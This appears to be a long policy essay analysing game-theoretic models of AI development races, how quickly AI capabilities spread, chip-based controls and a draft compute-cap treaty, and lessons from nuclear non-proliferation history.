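The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), assumes that teams are racing and predicts how many precautions they will drop. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

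Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it has also added ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

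*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

With µ at 2 and enmity at its maximum, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero, but with five teams the risk is 60%. Each team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it has less to fear from its own carelessness. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers the risk to 20%.

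Surprisingly, the risk can rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, µ at 2 and maximum enmity, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more chances, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

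There are exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. If skill matters little and enmity is low, full openness can be safer than letting each team know only about itself. The model also leaves out some dangers of ignorance. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each of two countries might think it was stronger and go to war.

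The model produces almost any level of risk, depending on quantities that governments can partly control. The extreme case gives fatalists some support, because as µ approaches zero, skill stops mattering, teams take no precautions and disaster becomes certain. To lower the risk, Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims.

The model is too pessimistic in assuming that no team can decline to race. But it also assumes that every team knows how to make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough, which is too optimistic because no real developer yet knows how to do that for superintelligence.

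### Models in which countries can hold back

Abraham and colleagues give two countries a choice between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for catastrophic risks that they share. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

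(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 20%, the gain is 18, so mutual caution is stable as long as the shared cost is more than 18. In this model somebody always builds AGI. Cooperation therefore does not change the first factor in the fatalist's equation, the chance that dangerous AI is built, but it can lower the second by making the AGI safer.

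People in a prisoner's dilemma can often cooperate if they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other later for cheating. This threat works poorly in an AI race. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with a probability *p* that nobody reaches AGI in a given round. While *p* is high, both countries care about the returns from ordinary AI and have time to punish cheating. As *p* falls, the prize for reaching AGI first outweighs everything else. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty will be easier to sustain while AGI is still distant, but governments are least likely to feel they need one then.

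Others have concentrated on how bad a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which is safe but slower. If the two countries are level, the winner takes everything and a modest advantage in speed usually decides the race, the paper's formulas give three outcomes. Both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

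The result is different when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both went at the same speed. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses because it has little to gain from hurrying, but the laggard still races because it is unlikely to win without cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

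(Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Anyone can check the algebra, but the 15% matters a great deal, and they chose it from surveys of AI researchers whose answers vary widely.)

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the case for racing from within. They say it makes sense for the United States to race only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if other countries know this. But if both things are true, racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

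1. A nuclear-armed rival that was about to lose its power to deter an attack might strike the data centres first.
2. AI could give such an advantage only if it improved very fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it.
3. Whoever controlled the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country, so a victory meant to protect democracy could end it.

A country could avoid the first danger if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, that a project this large is very hard to hide, and that a close race leaves no time for safety.

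They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, but only this order fits their text.) With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability *q* that its rival will hold back is above 1/9, or about 11%, since 10*q* is then greater than 2*q* + (1 − *q*). That is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. The threshold was 57% with the payoffs based on Carlsmith's example, so the trust a treaty requires depends heavily on how much countries gain from mutual caution.

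Katzke and Futerman argue against racing using the premises of those who favor it, but people can reject those premises. A government might expect AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, which would give it less reason to race but also less reason to fear an attack. Or it might want dominance for its own sake, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive.

Even a government that wants only to survive may race if it distrusts its rival. In another of their examples, American leaders think they have a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance of China building it if they don't. If they fear Chinese domination as much as extinction, they build, because building brings a 10% chance of disaster and waiting brings 20%. Persuading them to wait would mean lowering the chance that China builds it to below 10%, or convincing them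 that their own chance of losing control was more than 20%.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once a model includes existential risks that build up over time. These models differ in almost every detail, but in all of them countries have no reason to rush past a rival that is holding back if they think the shared danger is large enough compared with the prize.

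### The fatalist's rejoinders

Most of these models have two players, and trust is much harder to sustain with more. Suppose a country has the same payoffs as in the stag hunt above, but one reckless rival is enough to spoil the outcome. The country still has to be 57% sure that all its rivals will go slow. If they decide independently, it has to be 87% sure of each one when it has four rivals, and 97% sure when it has nineteen. This rejoinder will therefore be much stronger if the technology spreads.

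Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, offers the most systematic version of the pessimist's case. He argues that cooperation fails when five conditions hold:

1. There are several independent players.
2. Each player's choice can harm the rest.
3. Defecting pays whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated.
5. Nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

He thinks AI meets all five. He also compares it with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight counts, such as how easily inspectors can check compliance and how hard it is for newcomers to enter. He finds AI the harder case on each. He rates the problem on his "Tragedy Index" as orders of magnitude harder than climate change or nuclear weapons.

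The third condition is the disputed one. It holds in Carlsmith's example when the risks are low but not when they are high, so Dasdan assumes what the fatalist needs to prove when he lists it among the features of AI. His main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons. This shows how fast countries at war will adopt a useful weapon. But a drone does not threaten to destroy the country that launches it, so the war is weak evidence of how governments would treat a weapon that might. Dasdan's other conditions are easier to defend, and the fifth would make cooperation difficult even in a stag hunt if countries could not reassure one another.

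The rejoinder Aschenbrenner had in mind was secrecy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes Hunter Ash, who adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if another country uses its own. But building a superintelligence, he argues, is the same as using it, so if a rival builds an aligned one in secret, it is too late to retaliate.

Ash is right that retaliation cannot prevent cheating here. In a stag hunt it doesn't have to, because a country that believes in the danger would hurt itself by cheating. In the first version of Carlsmith's example, a secret project against a rival that was going slow would reduce the cheating country's payoff from 63 to 50. But secrecy does reduce confidence, which may not reach the 57% if each country suspects that the other's fear is fake. Inspectors' ability to detect a hidden project is therefore crucial.

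The most serious difficulty is a player who doesn't believe in the danger at all. Carlsmith concedes that such a player makes the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because it will rush whatever others do and sees no benefit in an agreement. If every risk in his example is zero, rushing alone is worth 100 and being left behind is worth 40. The payoff is 70 whether both go slow or both rush, so a government with those beliefs would expect to gain nothing from a treaty to go slow.

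A reckless country can also draw in a rival that believes the original high risk estimates. The rival gets a payoff of 33 by rushing and only 16 by standing aside, so it would join a race that it thought had a 55% chance of killing everyone.

However, joining is not always the best response. The figure of 33 assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that a second rushed project might add to the danger from the first. If a race between two reckless countries carried an extinction risk above about 77%, the believer would do better to stay out and hope its rival was lucky. Going slow would then be its best choice whatever the rival did.

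The reply about disbelief is therefore strong. But the structure of the race doesn't determine whether some capable player will stay unconvinced until it is too late. That depends on what particular leaders learn.

### What one country can settle by law

A government can enforce a penalty for rushing on companies in its own country, which no treaty can do. Suppose two companies are in the prisoner's dilemma described above, where rushing alone is worth 95 and both going slow is worth 68.6. A penalty of 30 for rushing cuts the 95 to 65. It also cuts the payoff when both rush from 65.5 to 35.5, just below the 36 that a company gets if it is left behind. Each company now does better by going slow, whatever the other does. If the companies are already in a stag hunt, the law helps by making each of them confident that the others will hold back.

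The law also binds companies that think the danger is nonsense. Carlsmith observes that governments already ban some kinds of research, including work on chemical and biological weapons. He expects that a government that seriously enforced a similar ban on dangerous AI work within its borders would deter most of it, although the rewards for breaking the law would be greater than under existing bans. Regulation would also reduce the independent players from every capable company to a few governments, which would make the problem of trust between them more manageable.

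Fines cannot settle the competition between the United States and China, because no authority can fine either government for rushing. If a government doesn't believe in the danger, nobody above it can make it comply. Governments also don't act with a single aim. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party facing an election every four years may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

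Countries can make losing less frightening. If each valued the other's victory at 70 instead of 40 in the original example, the trust required for going slow would fall from 57% to 46%. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convincingly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems.

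Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to a credible promise. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made overwhelmingly powerful, and the leaders who make the promise may change their minds or lose office. They think a credible promise would be difficult if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such power. It would be easier while rivals still doubted that anyone could gain a decisive advantage, because a modest reassurance might then be enough to keep them from going to war to prevent it.

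## Does the spread of AI technology defeat every restriction?

An agreement to slow AI development does little if someone outside it can soon build the same system. Yudkowsky made this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He wrote that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, followed by ever weaker groups with ever less compute. If powerful actors all held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

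Yudkowsky gave those numbers without a calculation. His argument also describes a deadline, and people sometimes meet deadlines.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom generalised the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity may have avoided one by luck, because a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium that only a large industrial effort can produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

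His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

1. States cannot police their people well enough to stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
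3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom sees four possible ways to avoid catastrophe. People could restrict the dangerous technology, change the range of human motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He doubts that anyone could stop technological development in general. Changing motives would help little against a cheap weapon unless the change reached nearly everybody. Policing could work, but in his most extreme example everyone wears a tag that records what they see and hear, and a tyrant could use the same system. He argues that nobody should be confident the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim it is true.

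The hypothesis is not fatalist, because its "unless" clause allows for a way to avoid catastrophe. For now, AI is also more like the real nuclear bomb than the imagined one made from a battery, because it requires advanced chips, much as the real bomb requires uranium. How long that lasts depends on how quickly developers learn to use fewer chips.

### How soon a weaker rival catches up

As algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They based the estimate on more than 200 test results published between 2012 and 2023.

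Suppose the leading developer stops and a rival with a fraction *f* of its compute carries on. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, the rival can match the leader after

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*f*)

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute must wait for the compute requirement to fall tenfold, which takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. A rival with a hundredth must wait for 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months.

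Later estimates make the range much wider. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) cites figures from 2024 to 2026 that run from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year (Barnett 2026). A threefold reduction is close to the eight-month estimate, while a sixtyfold reduction means the requirement halves every two months.

| Compute needed halves every | Rival with 10% of the leader's compute | Rival with 1% |
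|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

If AI technology spreads at the slow end of the range, a pause could keep even a strong rival behind for almost four years. At the fast end, the pause would fail within months, and Yudkowsky's figure of two years would be too high.

The formula also holds the rival's compute fixed. If the rival doubled its compute every year, the 27 months would shrink to about 16, so a pause needs controls on chips as well as on training. Progress can also come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. If a similar discovery were made on the first day of a pause, the rival with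 a tenth of the leader's compute would need about four months instead of 27.

A pause might itself change the rate of algorithmic progress. The historical figures come from a period when companies were hiring more researchers every year and giving them more chips to test ideas on. If the leading developers stopped that work, the remaining researchers would have smaller clusters and fewer published results to learn from, and progress would probably slow. But a pause could come too late to have this effect. Barnett points out that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without any large training run, so a limit on training alone would not stop them.

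### What the lag of open-weight models measures

Capabilities spread most quickly through open-weight models, because a group that downloads one does not have to train its own. Several organisations have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI found a four-month lag for the first months of 2026 on an index that combines many tests. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes another method, used by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. Since May 2024 this gap has mostly been between two and six months. It was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 175 for Amazon's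 Ergo and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Other tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open-weight models may therefore look better on familiar tests than they are on new problems. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind on hacking, down from an earlier gap of six to ten. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor was six to seven months behind.

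People who obtain a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an analysis by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models. Mozilla estimates the overall gap at 4.4 months, but notes that most people who download the largest models cannot run them. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it requires at least 64 specialised chips. The best model that fits on a single chip scores far lower. These hardware requirements protect people from amateurs more than from criminal organisations or states, which can rent or buy the chips. The protection is also temporary. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the earlier performance of frontier models within a year.

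The fatalist is right that finished capabilities spread quickly. Epoch AI's data even suggest that followers catch up faster than the catch-up formula predicts. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after using perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, a figure that Epoch AI labels speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which had taken about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh as many. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the formula predicts that a reduction this large would take 28 months.

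Algorithms may be improving faster than the older estimate implies. But followers can also copy the leaders, which the formula leaves out. They can read the leaders' research, see which approaches worked and, as American companies complain, train their own models on the leaders' outputs. They would lose most of that advantage if the leaders stopped before anyone had built a dangerous system, so the lag of open-weight models is weak evidence of how long a pause would last.

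### A developer that held something back

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026 shows how much a developer can withhold while still publishing its weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and the practice environments used to refine the model, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

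This is restraint by a company that could have advertised the higher score, and it counts against the claim that competition always makes developers publish everything they can. But a score of 81% leaves most of the ability intact and still beats the previous model's. General skill at programming carries over to hacking. Anyone with enough hardware can also train the published model further on the material that Moonshot left out, and no rival has to follow Moonshot's example. Removing data can slow the spread of a skill, but it is a weak defence against a determined group with money.

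### The part that is hard to copy

Chips spread much more slowly than software. According to the treaty paper, Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Perhaps two or three of TSMC's plants can use the process that most AI chips depend on. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, another essential part. The paper adds that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

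Training a frontier model also takes many chips, from 10,000 to 100,000 according to Barnett. The treaty paper prices 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost about $300 million and 100,000 about $3 billion, not counting buildings, electricity or staff. A criminal gang can't pay that, and a government that does will find it hard to hide the data centre. But running a finished model may take only a few chips.

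The United States has used this bottleneck against China since 2022 by cutting Chinese companies off from many advanced chips. The evidence on how well this works is thin and mixed. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, published in July 2026, describes Chinese developers as short of computing power because of the restrictions, but also says the shortage helped push them towards efficient models, such as those that activate only the parts a query needs. Barnett worries about smuggling as well as legal sales, and says the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, though most AI chips are still in American data centres.

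By late 2026 Chinese models were no more than some months behind American ones despite the controls. The controls may still have slowed them, since nobody knows how close they would be with unlimited chips. The controls are also a poor test of what a joint agreement could do. China has strong reason to get round American controls that aim to keep it behind, but would have less reason to evade limits that applied equally to the United States. China also worries about the technology spreading. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws.

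### How governments could lose the chance

Even if the chip supply gives governments their best means of controlling AI, the fatalist can still say they will wait too long to use it. In his paper, Barnett imagines that the major governments one day decide further development is too dangerous, and he lists 15 ways they might by then have lost the power to stop it. Some concern hardware, such as chips that nobody can trace. Others would undermine limits on training or mean a dangerous model already existed. The rest are political, including dependence on AI, lobbying by its developers and a war between the United States and China.

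Barnett sorts these developments by how easily governments could undo them. He thinks they could reverse four, including companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections. Another six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of hardware and more countries becoming able to make chips. The remaining five are close to irreversible: the development, release or escape of a dangerous model, a new and more efficient kind of AI, and continued algorithmic progress, which governments can't erase once it is known.

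He sets a low threshold for a "catastrophically dangerous" model. A model qualifies if it could do great harm, substantially help to build one that can, or be modified to do either. Once such a model exists, deleting it may not reassure anyone. Training leaves many copies on many machines, and the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, so a government that had destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival. Governments would then have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, and far more machines can run it than can train it.

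Waiting until the last moment to act is risky because nobody knows when that moment is. Researchers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, or say how many untracked chips are too many. Barnett therefore wants governments to take cheap steps now to keep a later halt possible. They could trace existing chips and require new ones to report their location. Small buyers could rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips, and countries could keep chipmaking machines away from states unlikely to accept inspections. He also recommends that developers report dangerous capabilities to governments, and that the United States and China start exchanging information.

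Barnett works at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, so we would expect him to find reasons to hurry. His advice could also apply at any date, since no one can ever show that a warning that the point of no return may be near is premature. But the steps he recommends require much less sacrifice than a halt, and they would be useful for milder policies too. His analysis also poses a problem for fatalists, because he treats the loss of control as something that has not happened yet and names decisions that would hasten or delay it.

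### A treaty built on chips

Barnett also helped write the draft treaty in the MIRI paper on premature superintelligence, which details how a halt might work. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The newer draft starts with an estimate of what narrower agreements would achieve. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition meant to include nearly every country.

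The draft would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations. Anyone could freely carry out a run of up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance, use only techniques from an approved list and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Larger runs would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This limit is low, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ operations DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

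To make these limits enforceable, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inside the declared facilities, they could use cameras, measurements of electricity and network traffic, and devices on the chips to tell training from ordinary use. They could also rerun a sample of the work to check that it matched the declaration. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

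The number 16 is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to do a given amount of computing. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in about a week, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could do small experiments. Reaching the main limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about two years.

One way round this is to link several such clusters over the internet. Ten of them, with about $5 million worth of chips in total, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 73 days if linking them didn't reduce efficiency. The draft forbids this by counting linked chips as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to find them. Its drafters think intelligence agencies could locate data centres of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A government may also refuse to let a rival's inspectors into secret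 military sites, even if it is obeying the rules. Devices that let inspectors monitor chips reliably from a distance might take two to five more years to develop.

Better algorithms would undermine the limits more slowly but more thoroughly. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods. That requirement would have to fall a thousandfold, to 10²⁴, before anyone could train one legally. This would take a little over six years if the requirement fell threefold each year, and about 20 months if it fell sixtyfold each year. Officials could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would subject more and smaller machines to inspection, eventually including home computers.

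For this reason the draft also restricts research into more capable general AI and into methods that would defeat inspection. Its drafters call this "normally a bad idea" but think the halt would fail without it. They expect it to be workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for experts who disappear from public work. How long the rest of the scheme would last depends most on this part, but it is also the least convincing. Research is harder to track than chips, which inspectors can count, because testing an idea may need only a few people and a modest computer.

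The drafters admit that the threshold is a guess, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also could not withdraw the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained above the threshold by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They concede that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement, and propose to build up to it in stages. They foresee that leaders who suspected a secret project might one day have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

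The treaty would probably fail as a permanent barrier, but it looks much better as a way to gain time, since every method of cheating is slower, more expensive or riskier than training in the open. Judging by the figures above, it could plausibly gain two to ten years if the major powers wanted it to work, with most of that time coming from the research restrictions.

### What a delay is worth if the technology spreads anyway

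When people can defend against a danger, the value of a delay depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to secure its systems after a new hacking ability appears at the frontier. If criminals get an open-weight model with that ability after four months, the hospital is exposed for five months, but if they get it after seven, it is exposed for only two. The three-month delay cuts the exposure by more than half, even though the criminals get the technology in both cases. Because frontier models keep improving, the hospital will always be exposed to some new methods of attack, but the delay reduces how many.

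The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag between open-weight and frontier models is leaving defenders less time to prepare. Defenders can also prepare faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI described how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A software company can respond by releasing fixes to users faster, whether or not anyone restricts the model.

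Open models help defenders as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts that Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, because defenders differ. A technology company can put a new model to work almost at once, while most hospitals have old equipment and small budgets. A few months' warning is most useful to organisations like hospitals, but only if somebody uses the time to help them. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open-weight ones.

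Some attacks may have no affordable defence. The treaty's drafters give biological weapons as a possible example, and think superintelligence could bring others that nobody has imagined. They add that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defenders win in the long run. Against a hostile superintelligence, a delay helps mainly by giving researchers more time to work on alignment.

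Even modest progress would then make a difference. Suppose researchers had a 10% chance each year of finding a method that works on a superintelligence. A delay of 27 months would give them a 21% chance of success, and a delay of five years would give them a 41% chance. A fatalist who considers five years practically worthless, with less than a 1% chance of success, would have to put the yearly chance below about 0.2%. The method would also have to reach the people who build the systems, and they would have to use it. The spread of technology would help it reach them, because a published safety technique spreads as easily as any other algorithm.

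## What past attempts to restrain dangerous technologies show

Governments have spent decades trying to keep countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they have restrained several other technologies that somebody badly wanted. These cases are evidence about which policies are feasible, although no government has ever tried to halt anything quite like AI.

### Forecasts that failed

In his 1960 speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow described two possible futures. If governments restricted nuclear arms, starting with a test ban, the world would run some risk. If they did not, China and several other countries would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. Snow called this second future a certainty, reasoning that if enough states made enough weapons, accident, folly or madness would set some off.

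In *The President's News Conference*, President Kennedy (1963) feared that the number of countries with nuclear weapons would grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. He also feared that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

Neither forecast came true. Six countries had the bomb by 1970, including Israel, which had built one in secret, and India became the seventh with its test in 1974. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine today. Professional analysts did no better than the politicians. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, recounts that in 1957 American intelligence agencies listed ten leading candidates for the bomb, including Canada and Japan, and expected Sweden to produce its first weapons in about 1961.

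The alarm may have helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and he said his numbers would come true "unless we are successful". That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) describes the old fear that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons as at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because people who held it adopted policies that stopped it from coming true.

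Snow's condition is a weaker excuse, because much of what he feared did happen, except for the explosions. The test ban was only partial, the superpowers went on adding warheads for another two decades, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Snow badly overestimated the risk. If his "certainty" meant a 90% chance of an accidental or hostile explosion every ten years, the chance of getting through the 66 years since his speech without one was about one in four million.

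But even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, there would have been about an even chance of avoiding one so far, so the absence of one doesn't show that the risk was negligible. There were also narrow escapes. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, which failed to explode. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. A critic of fatalism can fairly use the nuclear record as evidence that people can limit the spread of a weapon, but it is much weaker evidence that they can live safely with the weapons they have.

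### Why so few countries have the bomb

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* lists some 31 countries that have at least explored building nuclear weapons. Seventeen launched programmes and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its six warheads. So most countries that considered the bomb gave up the idea, although more than half of those that started a programme succeeded.

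Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, which kept the bomb away from small groups but not from industrial countries. Snow thought a dozen or more states could arm themselves within about six years, but Potter notes that many countries with the technical ability chose not to.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. It was weak at first, and Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares it to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out, as did several countries with active weapons programmes, and the treaty had no effective way to verify compliance.

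India's nuclear test in 1974 frightened governments into strengthening controls on the spread of nuclear weapons. Exporters agreed on a list of equipment to sell only to buyers that accepted inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, hired more professional staff. The United States repeated its promises to defend allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. The CIA had judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to follow India, but only three have acquired the bomb since.

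Coercion also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) describes how the United States used alliances, sanctions, sabotage and threats of preventive war, and how it persuaded or pressured West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. A reviewer of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, writing for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, says the book implies that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without these policies. The superpowers cooperated on this despite their bitter rivalry. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that they jointly blocked a route to the bomb that competition between suppliers would otherwise have opened.

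Scholars disagree about how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered. According to Potter, Etel Solingen found that most of the nine states she studied chose to stay non-nuclear before they ratified it, and that governments that want foreign trade and investment are less likely to seek the bomb. Jacques Hymans thinks the treaty looks successful mainly because few leaders have ever wanted nuclear weapons. Bleek found that signing the treaty didn't stop countries from starting weapons programmes but made them less likely to complete them.

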